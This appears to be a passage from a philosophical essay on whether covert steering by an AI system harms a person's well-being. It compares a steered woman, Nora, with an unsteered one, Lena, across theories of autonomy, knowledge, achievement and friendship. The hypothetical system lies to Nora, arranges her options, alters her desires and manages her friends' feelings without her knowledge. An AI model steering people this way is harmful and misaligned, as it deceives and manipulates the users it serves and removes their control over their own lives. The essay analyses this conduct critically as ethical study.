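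Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is about freedom more than autonomy, but it offers a stricter standard of independence. Pettit thinks a person is dominated, and so unfree, if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if they never use it. A slave whose kind master always lets her do as she likes is still unfree. Pettit counts covertly shaping people's desires and fixing which options come up as interference, so all three routes of steering qualify. If only people can dominate others, and AI systems can't, then the company that controls the system dominates Nora.

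This standard can also apply to Lena. If she lives in Nora's country and escaped steering only because of a clerical error, the system has the same power over her as over Nora. That is a good reason to object to the system's existence. But it is hard to believe that switching on such a system and never using it would make everyone's life go worse.

| Account | Nora, version one | Nora, version two | Steering that matters |
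|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Autonomous | Autonomous | Only steering that makes her act on desires she disowns |
| Christman (2009) | Autonomous in her basic values | Depends on how she would react to the truth | Changing desires |
| Raz | Not autonomous, if arranging options or selecting true reports is manipulation | Not autonomous | Changing desires, and perhaps the other routes |
| Pettit | Not free | Not free | All three routes, even if unused |

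The verdicts might change if Nora had knowingly signed up for the steering as an adult. Frankfurt and Christman could then treat the system like a matchmaker she had hired. But some philosophers hold that a person who lives under someone else's control isn't autonomous, even if she freely agreed to it. Pettit's verdict would depend largely on whether she could cancel the arrangement.

### If every choice is arranged anyway

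Cass Sunstein's defence of nudging could also be used to defend the system. A nudge influences what people choose without removing any options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Sunstein argues that some such influence is inevitable, because a form has to have some default, and even a sunny day or a steep hill affects what people do. If he is right, Lena's surroundings also influenced her choices.

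Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, accepts that people need defaults, since they have too many choices to think about each one. But he denies that someone must therefore arrange those defaults deliberately. Many old cities grew gradually without a planner, and calling their layout "urban planning" would obscure how they differ from planned cities. Lena's three vacancies are similar, in that nobody arranged them to lead her toward a particular outcome.

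Koralus thinks nudging becomes a threat to autonomy when AI does it on a large scale. A traditional nudge affects one decision and is usually the same for everyone. AI could influence almost every decision someone makes, in a different way for each person. When everyone is nudged differently, people have trouble recognizing the nudging as a group and holding anyone accountable for it. People also discover what they value partly by making decisions, so a system that frames most of their decisions can shape the standards they would use to judge it.

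Koralus uses "autonomy" to mean owning your judgements. In his view, an outside influence leaves a judgement yours if it helps you towards views that would survive an appropriate range of further questions. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. Left alone, he would pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would stick to that choice if he thought about it. But a banner showing what is most popular makes him worry about missing out, so he orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection.

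By this standard, Nora may own more of her choices than we would expect. If she would still want her job after asking about the pay, the hours and the alternatives, her judgement is fairly stable. She doesn't have to consider every alternative. Koralus says that someone enjoying dinner with friends needn't ask whether even lovelier friends are sitting at another table. But he also requires the outside influence to be aimed at helping the person reach stable views. The system is aimed at a particular choice, so it fails this requirement even when Nora would keep her choice.

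Koralus argues against Sunstein by citing evidence that the wording of a choice often makes little difference, and that the apparent effects of nudges may disappear after correcting for publication bias. This weakens his own warning, because a world full of AI nudges might then be less dangerous than he fears. However, the experiments with writing assistants suggest that AI can do more than change how a choice is worded. A bigger limitation is that Koralus is mostly concerned with people's ability to learn and adapt, which would be a good reason to protect autonomy even if autonomy were only a means to other things.

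### Autonomy on published lists

Objective-list theorists can count Nora's lack of autonomy as a loss in itself if autonomy is on their list. Reichlin (2025) says in *The Desirability of the Good* that autonomy appears in nearly all discussions of these theories, though sometimes under another name. The names matter, as we can see by comparing his list with those in Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being*, John Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986), Mark Murphy's *Natural Law and Practical Rationality* (2001) and Guy Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013).

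| List | Is autonomy on it? | Closest item |
|---|---|---|
| Finnis | Not by name | Practical reasonableness |
| Griffin | Yes | Autonomy, as one of the "components of human existence" |
| Murphy | Not by name | Excellence in agency |
| Fletcher | No | Self-respect |
| Hooker | Yes | Autonomy |
| Reichlin | Yes | "Autonomy or freedom" |

Practical reasonableness and excellence in agency are largely about choosing well. Nora can weigh three jobs as intelligently as Lena, so in version one she may lose little of either. Finnis also wants people's actions to express values they have freely ordered for themselves, so he has a clearer objection to version two. Under Fletcher's list, a loss of autonomy would not in itself lower Nora's well-being.

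We can't settle whether autonomy belongs on lists of what is good for people by counting how many lists include it. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) says that he and many others assume an autonomous life is better, other things being equal. Widespread agreement on an assumption is only weak evidence for it, so we need an argument.

### Comparing two lives

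Hooker tests whether something is good in itself as follows:

1. Imagine two lives that are as similar as possible, except that one contains more of the supposed good.
2. Ask which life is better for the person living it. If the life with more of it isn't better, the thing is not good in itself.
3. If that life is better, look for the best explanation. The thing may be good in itself, or it may have brought other goods with it.

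Hooker imagines two lives with equal pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement, and judges the more autonomous one better. He argues that a more autonomous life need not contain more of these other goods, because people who run their own lives also miss opportunities, ruin friendships and fail at things. He concludes that the best explanation of why the more autonomous life is better is that autonomy is good in itself.

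Nora and Lena are close to being such a pair, but Nora is also mistaken about who chose her options. We can reduce this difference by giving Lena a mistaken belief that matters as much. Suppose she never learns that the man who raised her was not her father. Many people may still think Lena has the better life, but they will probably be less sure, which suggests that ignorance explains part of the original reaction.

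A bigger problem is Hooker's working definition of autonomy, on which a person is autonomous to the extent that she has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has considered those judgements at least once. He says Jill would lack autonomy if Jack severely restricted her important options, or controlled her choices by controlling her value judgements. In version two, the system treats Nora much as Jack treats Jill. In version one, though, her choices reflect her own values and she has as many options as Lena, so the two women seem equally autonomous by Hooker's definition. His argument therefore doesn't show that Nora has lost anything in that version.

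A list theorist can repeat the comparison using Raz's kind of independence instead. Many people will again prefer Lena's life, but this is a separate judgement. Someone could reasonably reject it while agreeing with Hooker that it is good to have options and act on one's own values.

Another of Hooker's tests is whether we feel sympathy for people who lack the thing in question. He thinks we feel sympathy for people who lack autonomy and have nothing to make up for it, and that this makes sense only if we think their lives are worse. In Nora's case, it is hard to tell this sympathy from indignation at what the system did to her.

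### Why autonomy might be good

In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Thomas Hurka argues that autonomy is valuable because it is good to be an agent who determines what happens in the world. A woman who picks one career out of ten determines that she will have that career and that she won't have any of the other nine. With only one career open to her, she would have determined less. This explains why having options can be good for someone even if she takes the best one and never regrets passing up the others.

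But Nora and Lena each turned down two jobs, so counting rejected options doesn't separate them. To explain why Lena has more agency, we have to say why a planner reduces Nora's control when chance doesn't reduce Lena's. The answer may be what would have happened if their tastes had been different. Suppose the system is steering Nora towards a particular job. If she had been drawn to one of the others, the system would have changed the list and she would have ended up in the same job, whereas Lena would have ended up in a different one. Lena's preferences therefore affect where she works in a way that Nora's don't. This explanation is convincing when the system would steer Nora to the same job whatever her tastes, but less so if it only predicts what she will like and shows it to her.

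Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. Suppose one man freely chooses to become a swindler, and a system secretly steers another away from swindling and into nursing. On Raz's view, the nurse loses no valuable autonomy if he would have used it only to swindle people. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's condition is too strong. People may disagree about whether the swindler's life is any better for being his own, but the dispute doesn't affect Lena's case, because her work and friendships are worthwhile.

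Raz also thinks autonomy matters particularly in societies where marriage and work depend on individual choice, because people there can prosper only by choosing for themselves. Nora is a problem for this view because, by most measures, she prospers in such a society. Raz can deny that she prospers only by saying that prospering there partly *consists* in running one's own life, which may be true but would need an argument.

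### Useful but not good in itself

Autonomy could be very valuable without being good in itself. Crisp explains why we value our independence by pointing to the benefits it usually brings. Hooker's comparison sets these benefits aside, but they may still influence our reactions.

Reichlin defends autonomy partly by pointing to how people react to losing it. He cites the decline in well-being when old people become dependent on others, and the depressing effect of losing political freedoms. But these people know what they have lost, and they can no longer do things they used to do. We would expect the same distress if autonomy were valuable only as a means to other things. Their distress is also weak evidence about someone who never notices a loss.

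Dive (2019), in *The value of autonomy*, argues that autonomy has only instrumental value. She claims that one advantage of this view is that it gives sound reasons for overriding choices that could cause harm. But something can be good in itself and still matter less than avoiding serious harm. Dive also calls autonomy "a vital component of human flourishing", which sounds closer to Hooker's view than to hers, because a component of flourishing is part of it and not just a means to it.

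In Crisp's example, R runs her own life but enjoys none of it. This doesn't show that autonomy is merely useful either, since autonomy could still improve an enjoyable life like Lena's.

The view that autonomy is good only for its effects explains most of the everyday evidence. The case that autonomy is good in itself depends on comparisons like Hooker's. These give it some support, but in version one they give less than we would expect from how often autonomy appears on lists of what is good for people.

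### The alienation objection

Peter Railton thinks that what is good for someone must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He calls a theory without this connection "an intolerably alienated conception" of her good. This objection to list theories has little force in version one, because both women want to run their own lives. In version two neither does, so a list theorist who says that Lena is better off because she has autonomy has to say that it benefits her even though it means nothing to her.

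Friendship is easier than autonomy to defend against this objection. Friendship involves caring about someone, so nobody can have it and be completely unmoved by it, but a person can run her own life without caring that she does. Hooker replies with the example of a woman who didn't choose an important relationship and resents it for years, then realises that it was one of the best things in her life. He thinks the relationship was good for her all along, and would have been even if she had never realised it. That is plausible, but many of us will think so partly because we imagine her being right when she changes her mind, and Lena need never change hers.

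Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory allows people to be alienated from their own good. His example is John, who thinks nothing can benefit him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets some ordinary thing he wanted, he insists it doesn't benefit him, and a desire theorist has to say he is wrong. Lena is more completely alienated from autonomy than John is from what he got, because he at least wanted it, while she doesn't want autonomy, enjoy it or think it matters.

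Alwood's survey shows that the objection also comes in stronger and weaker versions. Richard Arneson discusses the claim that something can't benefit a person if it leaves her utterly cold. If that is true, Lena's autonomy does her no good in version two. Fletcher describes a weaker requirement, that nobody can have a high level of well-being while being left cold. Lena meets this requirement because she enjoys her friends and her work. A list theorist could therefore accept it and still count her autonomy as a smaller good that she doesn't care about.

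Reichlin replies that most people who don't want one of the goods on his list would come to value it once they experienced it, as shy people sometimes do with friendship. This reply doesn't work well for hidden steering. Nora's life already feels exactly like Lena's, so no new experience would lead her to value autonomy. She would have to learn the truth, and even then she might not care. Reichlin also allows that autonomy may be less valuable for some people, such as those who find decisions distressing. By extension, it might have some value for Lena in version two, but less than it did while she cared about it.

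The objection seems less fair when someone uses it to defend the system, because the system caused Nora's indifference. If a drug made a father stop caring about his daughter, we wouldn't conclude that having her in his life had never been good for him. Likewise, Nora's indifference doesn't show that autonomy is worthless to her. But this reply doesn't help with Lena, whose indifference arose without interference. If autonomy is worth nothing to Lena, Nora can't be worse off than Lena for lacking it.

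A list theorist could count manipulation as bad in itself, as Parfit's list did, instead of relying on Lena's autonomy. Only Nora is manipulated, so she would be worse off even if autonomy did nothing for Lena. A similar objection still applies, because it is as hard to see why manipulation is bad for someone who wouldn't mind it as why autonomy is good for someone who doesn't want it. But the suspicious cause of Nora's indifference is relevant here, since the theorist no longer has to claim that Lena benefits from something she doesn't care about.

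Alternatively, the theorist could accept that autonomy is good only for people who care about it, and compare Nora with the person she would have been if the system had left her alone. If she would have kept wanting to run her own life, and done so, the system deprived her of a good by removing both her autonomy and her interest in it. The same may be true of Mira, who never wanted to run her own life but would probably have grown up wanting to if the system hadn't prevented it.

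## What do false beliefs and arranged achievements cost?

Nora may be missing goods besides autonomy. A review of Hurka's *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives his list of goods as pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, with no separate place for autonomy. Nora has as much pleasure as Lena, and we can assume she is as virtuous, so a theorist who accepts this list has to look for a loss in her knowledge, achievements and friendships.

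### What Nora gets wrong

When a system steers someone by lying, the lie tends to lead to more false beliefs as the person reasons from it. Suppose the system tells Nora that a firm she would have liked is about to close. She doesn't apply, warns a friend against applying, and concludes that the whole industry is in decline. She may then vote for a candidate who promises to rescue it.

A system that tells Nora only selected truths does less damage. She can be right about each job, friend and event in the news. Her main mistake is to think that nothing chooses her options to influence her. She also makes smaller, related mistakes, thinking that only three suitable jobs were open and that she met her friends by chance. Lena believes the same things about her own life, and she is right. In version two, Nora is also wrong about her own mind, because she thinks she simply grew out of wanting to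 run her own life.

### Which truths are worth knowing

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker argues that important knowledge is good for people in itself, using the same comparison of two lives that he uses for autonomy. He denies that the better-informed life is better only because it contains more of some other good. Knowledge can reduce someone's pleasure or damage her friendships, and it isn't an achievement if she never pursued it.

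The word "important" matters here because some knowledge is trivial. In lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) recalled that Nozick once asked him, in a job interview at Harvard, whether it is good in itself to know how many grains of sand there are on the beach at Coney Island. Hurka now answers that such knowledge has some value, but so little that it is almost never worth the effort of acquiring.

Hurka thinks knowledge is more valuable when it is more general, and a truth can be general in two ways. It can cover a lot of the world, as the laws of motion do, or a person can use it to explain many other things she knows. Biologists who study a single pond know about a small part of the world, but they can explain how a change in the water's temperature affects one species after another. Hurka suspects that this second kind of generality matters more.

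He illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. Each truth a person knows is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other truth she has used it to explain, directly or indirectly. Seven unconnected truths are worth 7 units. If one truth instead explains two others, and each of those explains two more, the top truth is worth 7, the middle two are worth 3 each, and the bottom four are worth 1 each, for a total of 17.

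If the top belief is false, the truths below it keep their value. A false belief justified by the evidence might be worth half as much as knowledge. The top belief would then be worth 3.5, and the total would be 13.5.

We can apply this to seven of Nora's beliefs. Four are about plain facts: where she works, what she does there, who her closest friend is, and whom she no longer sees. Two more, that only three suitable jobs were open and that she met her friends by chance, explain those facts. At the top is her belief that nothing chooses her options to influence her. We can assume that Lena knows the seven matching truths about her own life. Nora's last three beliefs are false, though she has as much evidence for them as Lena has for hers. On Hurka's figures, using a justified false belief to explain another belief is worth half a unit if the other belief is knowledge, and a quarter if it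 is false too.

| | Top belief explains the other six | Top belief explains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 17 | 11 |
| Nora, told only truths | 10 | 7.5 |
| Nora, also deceived about the four plain facts | 6 | 4.5 |

The second column is more realistic. The fact that nobody steers Lena doesn't explain much about her life. Her three vacancies and her friendships came about for unrelated reasons. But the fact that the system steers Nora explains her job, her friendships and the news she reads. If she learned this and how the system had arranged these things, she would know seven connected truths worth 17 units, which is more than Lena's 11. Hurka would probably value this knowledge even more highly, because he thinks it is especially good to explain different kinds of thing at once, as Newton did with the motions of falling bodies and planets.

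So Nora's false belief is central, mainly because it keeps her from knowing the truth. She is 3.5 units behind Lena and 9.5 behind where she would be if she knew what was going on. Hurka attaches no importance to the particular numbers, and the difference between these two comparisons doesn't depend on them.

Hooker also thinks that knowing important facts about yourself benefits you more than knowing general truths about physics or biology, which is another reason to take Nora's mistake seriously. This reason has limited force in version one, since Nora knows her own character, tastes and failings as well as Lena knows hers. It matters more in version two, where Nora misunderstands how her own values changed. Hooker adds that knowing something true of both you and everyone else is better still, so if the system steers the whole country, Nora is missing an even more valuable truth.

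### Truth, justification and understanding

Some philosophers think the value of knowledge comes entirely from true belief, while others think justification or understanding has a value of its own (*The Value of Knowledge*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

If only justification mattered, Nora would lose nothing, because she has the same evidence as Lena and reasons from it equally well. If only true belief mattered, she would lose something for each false belief, and a system that told her only truths would do her little harm. If understanding matters most, she could lose a lot even when every report she reads is accurate, because she is wrong about how the facts of her life fit together.

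In his first lecture, Hurka (2024) gives some value to both truth and justification. He tentatively thinks that justification alone is worth more than truth alone, since a careful scientist with a false theory has done better than a careless one who happens to be right. But he thinks a justified true belief has the full value of knowledge only if the facts help to explain why the person has her evidence.

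One of his examples shows why true belief isn't enough. You rely on a thermometer that gives random readings, but an angel who wants you to be right quickly changes the room's temperature to match them. Your beliefs about the temperature are always true, yet you don't seem to know what it is. A system could do the same for Nora. Suppose it tells her that a woman called Ana loves hiking, and then gets Ana interested in it. By the time they meet, Nora's belief is true, but only because the system changed Ana to fit it. A system with enough control could make most of Nora's beliefs true in this way without giving her much knowledge.

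### Everyone is ignorant of what shaped them

Lena doesn't know why those three firms were hiring, or why she likes some people and not others. Nobody knows more than a fraction of what made them who they are. If this doesn't make Lena's life go badly, it may seem odd to think that Nora's ignorance makes hers worse.

Hurka gives some value to a justified false belief and none to having no belief. So on his view, Nora isn't worse off than Lena because she has a false belief where Lena merely lacks one. Besides, Lena surely has false beliefs about her past too.

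A more promising question is how much the missing truth would explain. If Lena investigated her three vacancies, she would find a retirement at one firm and a new contract at another, but neither would help explain how she met her friends. Nora is missing one fact that would explain much of her adult life and that concerns something still happening. Hurka thinks that to know something, you need a roughly accurate idea of how your evidence is connected to the facts, but he doesn't expect this idea to go back further than the recent past, let alone to the Big Bang. By a similar standard, we could excuse Nora for not knowing the remote causes of her life and still count it as a loss that she doesn't know what selected this morning's news.

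The objection does show that we shouldn't exaggerate this loss. Nora knows almost as much as Lena about almost everything, and both know very little of what there is to know.

### Two careers

Hooker argues that significant achievement is also good in itself. People sometimes sacrifice pleasure, friendship and other knowledge to achieve something, and they can succeed without ever finding out, so these other goods can't always explain why the achievement benefits them.

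Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable. Being on top of Mount Everest is not good in itself, but climbing it is an achievement and arriving by helicopter is not. Difficulty varies from person to person, so tying shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because difficult tasks exercise the will and competent action exercises reason. According to a review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks exercising both in one task is worth more than exercising each in a separate task.

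Suppose the system selects restoring old bridges as Nora's career, steers her to a job at an engineering firm, and then stops intervening. After years of training, she saves a bridge that other engineers had given up on. The work is difficult, and she does it competently. Bradford's definition doesn't require people to choose their own goals, and many people get theirs from others, such as a teacher who notices that a child is good at mathematics. On this account, Nora has achieved as much as she would have if she had found the job herself.

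Hurka's theory allows for a loss even here. He measures achievement in the same way as knowledge, except that a goal is more valuable the more other goals a person achieved as means to it. Suppose that Nora trained as an engineer and saved the bridge partly to make her own way in the world. She pursued that larger goal sensibly but didn't reach it, because the system was directing her. If the larger goal is at the top of a structure of seven goals, it is worth 3.5 instead of 7, while the bridge and her other successes keep their full value. In version two, neither woman has this goal, so Nora can't fail at it.

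In the second career, the system also removes obstacles. It gets the firm to turn away a better-qualified applicant, gives Nora the easiest contracts, and secretly corrects her calculations. Turning away the other applicant makes getting the job less of an achievement for Nora, but doesn't detract from what she does once she has it.

The easy contracts do reduce what Nora achieves, though philosophers disagree about why. For Bradford, a task is difficult if it takes a lot of effort. Hurka objects that a great violinist who plays a very complex piece without effort has surely achieved something. He measures difficulty by how many steps a task has and how varied and precise they are. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) similarly argues that views like Bradford's focus too narrowly on the will and overlook other capacities that an achievement can exercise. Simple repairs take less effort and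 are less complex, so they are lesser achievements on either measure. But suppose the system gives Nora demanding work and makes sure she is never tired or discouraged. Her work then takes less effort but is just as complex, so she achieves less on Bradford's view and no less on Hurka's.

The secret corrections are the most damaging. For Hurka, an achievement requires that a person's competence explain her success in roughly the way she expected. He imagines an archer who aims well, but one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The archer wouldn't have hit the target if he had aimed differently, but hitting it isn't an achievement. If Nora's own design would have brought the bridge down, saving the bridge isn't her achievement either.

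Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, reaches a similar result by requiring that a person's actions make success likely and that she takes them because they do. His example is Oliver, who sets up a pornography company to become a millionaire by the age of 24. A new government bans the business, and his rich uncle dies of outrage on learning what Oliver does for a living. Oliver becomes a millionaire by inheriting the uncle's money, not through his own competent efforts.

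However, if the system checked Nora's calculations and found nothing to correct, the achievement would be hers. The bridge would be standing because she got the calculations right, even though the system was ready to intervene.

### Luck, help and confusion

Ordinary achievements also depend on luck and help. Bradford points out that luck played a part in the development of penicillin. Hurka imagines an Olympic sprinter who has a 30% chance of winning, runs as well as she can, and wins because her rivals fall slightly short of their best. Her victory is an achievement even though she was more likely to lose. Researchers have supervisors, and novelists have editors. If luck and help don't cancel these people's achievements, it may seem unfair to count Nora's for less because an AI system helped her.

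In these cases, though, the person's own skill still does much to explain the result. The sprinter needed her rivals to run slightly below their best, but she also had to run very fast. Similarly, if a donor secretly pays a student's fees, she still earns her degree, because the money only gives her the chance to do so. If someone else sits her exams, she hasn't earned it, whether or not she knows about the arrangement. Whether a system's help undermines an achievement therefore depends on how much of the work the system did, and secrecy makes little difference in itself.

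Nora also doesn't need to understand everything that contributed to her success. Bradford thinks a person with a hopelessly confused idea of what she is doing can't achieve anything by it, but she accepts that some confusion is harmless. In her example, Rudy drives well but believes that his car runs on AA batteries. Bradford thinks he would be a more competent driver if he knew how the engine worked, and von Kriegstein replies that he would only be a more competent mechanic. Von Kriegstein seems right. Likewise, Nora's false belief about why she gets contracts doesn't affect how well she repairs bridges. But if she were trying to build a business by winning over clients, and the system was sending them to her regardless, she would be wrong about the very thing she was trying to do.

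On these accounts, Mira can achieve more than we might expect. Hurka thinks that the goal of an achievement can be trivial, and his favourite examples are games. It doesn't matter whether a ball ends up in a hole in the ground, but the rules of golf forbid the easy ways of getting it there, so playing well is difficult. If Mira's game is complex and the system plays fairly, she can achieve something by winning, even though the system gave her the desire to play. She achieves much less if it lets her win, or if the game is as repetitive as work on an assembly line.

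### Arranged friendships

Hooker counts friendship as a separate good, not a kind of achievement. He argues that a further achievement benefits someone less if she already has many. Yet a person with many achievements and no friends would benefit hugely from making her first friend. That would be hard to explain if friendship were just another achievement.

Nora and her friends really are fond of each other, so their friendship is just as real even though the system arranged for them to meet. Two children can likewise become friends because a teacher sat them together for that purpose.

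Reminding Ana to call Nora does no harm, since Ana still calls because she cares. But suppose the system goes further and writes affectionate messages that Ana sends without reading. Then the friendship is less close than it looks, because Nora thinks Ana understands her when much of that understanding comes from the system. If Ana feels nothing for Nora and only follows the system's suggestions, Nora doesn't have a friend at all, just as the deceived businessman didn't have a loving family.

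The case is harder if the system makes Ana genuinely fond of Nora by changing what she likes in people. Affection often has strange causes, and we don't usually dismiss it for that reason. A reasonable test is whether Ana's feelings respond to Nora herself. If Ana worries when Nora is unhappy and would be hurt if Nora treated her badly, it is hard to deny that they are friends. It is much easier to deny if the system has to keep renewing Ana's affection and would do so however Nora behaved.

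Hooker describes Frieda, who has forgiven her moody and sometimes self-destructive friend Markus and stayed interested in him for decades. He thinks this is an impressive achievement as well as a friendship. If a system settled every quarrel between Nora and Ana before either of them noticed, they could have the friendship without that achievement.

### Which goods survive

The table shows how each kind of steering affects the three goods if the system does nothing else. The last row covers secret help, which can accompany any of the others.

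| What the system does | Knowledge | Achievement | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranges options | Survives, except about how her options arose | Survives, apart from any goal of making her own way | Survives |
| Selects true information | Particular facts survive, but her overall picture may be false | Survives if she does the work | Survives |
| Tells lies | Lost wherever the lies and her conclusions from them reach | Survives unless the lies hide a failure or make her success an accident | Survives unless the lies are about whether her friends care |
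| Changes her desires | Survives, except about how her values changed | Survives, including in her new pursuits | Survives if she and her friends still care about each other |
| Secretly does the work or manages her friends' feelings | False beliefs about her own success and her friends | Reduced or lost | Reduced or lost |

Changing someone's desires does surprisingly little damage to these goods. Mira could be an excellent player with close friends and an accurate view of nearly everything except where her tastes came from. A list theorist who thinks she is still much worse off than she would have been without the system has to rely mainly on autonomy to explain why.

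## How large is the loss, and can benefits outweigh it?

So far we have assumed that Nora and Lena have the same experiences, which leaves out any good the steering does. A system that chooses Nora's job could also send her to a better doctor, or introduce her to people she enjoys more than those she would have met by chance. Whether gains like these could make up for her losses depends partly on how large the losses are.

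### Putting the goods on one scale

An objective-list theorist might score the two lives in version one as follows. The figures are illustrative, and pleasure is on a smaller scale than in the original case.

| | Pleasure | Autonomy | Knowledge | Achievement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 26 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 50 |
| Nora | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 37 |

Nora is 13 units behind. If the steering also adds more than 13 units of health or pleasure to her life, she ends up better off than Lena. For example, the system might steer her to a doctor who finds a tumour early. If that is worth 15 units to her, her total rises to 52.

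The gap depends heavily on the weight given to autonomy, which accounts for 8 of the 13 units. Leaving autonomy off the list, as Fletcher does, would reduce the gap to 5, while doubling its weight would increase the gap to 21.

A longer life could also close the gap. If the totals cover fifty years, Nora's life contains 0.74 units of good a year, and eighteen more years at that rate would take her just past Lena. This assumes that the good in a life is the sum of the good in each year, with every year counted equally.

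### Compared with what?

Lena is a useful control, but Nora wouldn't have led Lena's life without the system. She might have had no help from AI, or an AI that advised her openly. Or she might have lived among ordinary advertisers and politicians, who also influence people without always telling them, but less effectively and usually in competition with one another.

The table gives invented scores for Nora's life in each of these situations, with a separate scale for each column. Without AI, she has more illness and duller work. With an open adviser, she sometimes ignores good advice, so she is slightly less happy than when the system steers her. The hybrid theory is the version that counts false pleasures at a tenth of their size, and the desire theory is the simple version.

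| Nora's life | Hedonism | Hybrid | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly steered by AI | 26 | 20.6 | 14 | 37 |
| No AI | 18 | 18 | 10 | 38 |
| Openly advised by AI | 25 | 25 | 22 | 49 |
| Advertisers and politicians | 22 | 22 | 18 | 42 |

On these figures, the hedonist thinks the steered life is the best of the four. The hybrid theorist and the desire theorist think it is better than life without AI but worse than the other two lives. The list theorist ranks it last, just below life without AI. In version two, where Nora no longer has the wish that the steering frustrates, her steered life scores 20 on the desire theory and moves from third to second.

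The desire theorist's score for ordinary life also depends on exactly what Nora wants. If she only wants to be largely in charge, ordinary life scores 18, because advertisers and politicians leave her largely in charge. But if she wants nobody ever to influence her choices in secret, advertisers and politicians frustrate that wish too, and the score falls to 6. Life with the AI then looks better, since her wish is frustrated either way and the AI gets her more of the other things she wants.

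The right baseline depends on what we want to know. Suppose a man pulls a swimmer out of a river and then steals her wallet. She is better off than if he had never come along, but worse off than if he had only rescued her. Similarly, Nora can be better off than she would have been without AI and still lose a great deal through the steering. Someone who defends the steering by its benefits should compare it with open advice. If Nora would have gone to a better doctor when openly advised to, then having that doctor isn't a benefit of the steering.

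How much secrecy adds to the benefits of steering is an empirical question. If telling people about an influence generally left its effect intact, as it did in Williams-Ceci's experiment, developers could disclose what their systems do and lose few of the benefits. But one short writing task is little evidence that this result holds generally.

### Goods that resist trading

A list theorist may think that health and pleasure shouldn't make up for lost autonomy so easily. The theorist could set a threshold, for example that no life with less than 4 units of autonomy can be worth more than 40 overall. Finding the tumour then raises Nora's well-being from 37 to only 40, so she stays below Lena.

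But suppose Nora later develops a painful illness that would normally lower her well-being by 5 units. Without the limit, her total would fall from 52 to 47. Since that is still above the limit of 40, the theory implies that the illness doesn't make her worse off and that curing it would do her no good. This is very hard to believe. The threshold also means that a tiny difference in autonomy can make a large difference to well-being. With 60 units of other goods, Nora's life would be worth 40 if she had 3.9 units of autonomy and 64 if she had 4.

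Giving autonomy absolute priority has even harsher results. If any increase in autonomy outweighs any amount of pleasure or health, a life of agony is better than a pleasant life with slightly less autonomy. A milder view is that people can be compensated for small losses of autonomy but not for losing most of it. This is more attractive but has trouble with gradual steering. Suppose the system lowers Nora's autonomy from 10 to 2 in eighty small steps, and adds enough pleasure at each step to leave her better off than before. If every step is an improvement, it seems that the whole series must be one too. To deny this, the theorist has to say that at some point no amount of pleasure can make up for losing another 0.1 units, and it is hard to see where that point would be.

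Griffin hesitates about a personal despot who could offer him much better experiences, which suggests that someone can care a great deal about autonomy and still be willing to trade it for large enough benefits.

Autonomy might instead affect how much other goods are worth. Raz's claim that people in societies like Nora's can prosper only by choosing for themselves suggests something like this. Suppose Nora has a fifth of Lena's autonomy, so her other goods count at a fifth of their value, while Lena's count in full. Leaving out any value autonomy has in itself, Lena's goods are worth 40 and Nora's are worth 7. Each further unit of health or pleasure adds only 0.2 to Nora's total, so she would need another 165 units to catch up.

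That would make compensation almost impossible. But if the rule applied to pain as well, Nora's toothache would be only a fifth as bad for her as the same toothache would be for Lena. The rule would also imply that pleasures are worth very little to small children, who don't yet run their own lives. The rule is more plausible if it applies only to achievement. Nora's 5 units of achievement would then count as 1, and the gap would grow from 13 to 17. A large enough gain in health could still make up for that.

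A list theorist who wants to resist trading autonomy for other benefits does better to give autonomy a large weight. It then takes larger benefits to make up for a loss of autonomy, but pain and illness still matter.

### If you don't know which theory is true

Nobody knows which theory of well-being is correct. About 970 professional philosophers answered a question on the subject in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. The figures below include everyone who accepted or leaned towards a view, and they add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one.

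| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Objective list | 53.2% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% |
| Other | 20.1% |

Thirteen people wrote in a hybrid theory. These percentages aren't the probabilities that the theories are true, and only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey. The results also don't show that half the respondents would think Nora worse off than Lena, because someone can accept an objective-list theory without including autonomy on the list.

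MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that we should treat uncertainty about morality much as we treat uncertainty about facts. Where the theories allow it, they recommend multiplying the value each theory gives an option by your credence in that theory (your confidence in it, from 0 to 1), adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

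The original case, in which Nora and Lena have equal experiences, doesn't require this arithmetic. They are equally well off under hedonism, while Lena is better off under the simple desire theory and most lists that include autonomy. The tie under hedonism doesn't offset the loss under the other theories, because hedonism gives no advantage to being steered. Similarly, a coin toss that loses you £10 on tails and wins you nothing on heads is a bad bet, however likely heads is. Bykvist makes the same point in *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* about a diner choosing between meat and vegetables. If the vegetables are as good a choice on one moral view and better on another, the diner can choose them without comparing values across the two views.

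This reasoning works only if no theory you take seriously ranks Nora higher. MacAskill and colleagues write that having objective goods is not bad for people in itself on any theory of well-being. That seems slightly too strong, because a woman who longs for someone else to make her decisions is worse off on a desire theory when nobody does. But Nora has no such longing in version one, so the conclusion holds for her, though it doesn't establish how large the loss is.

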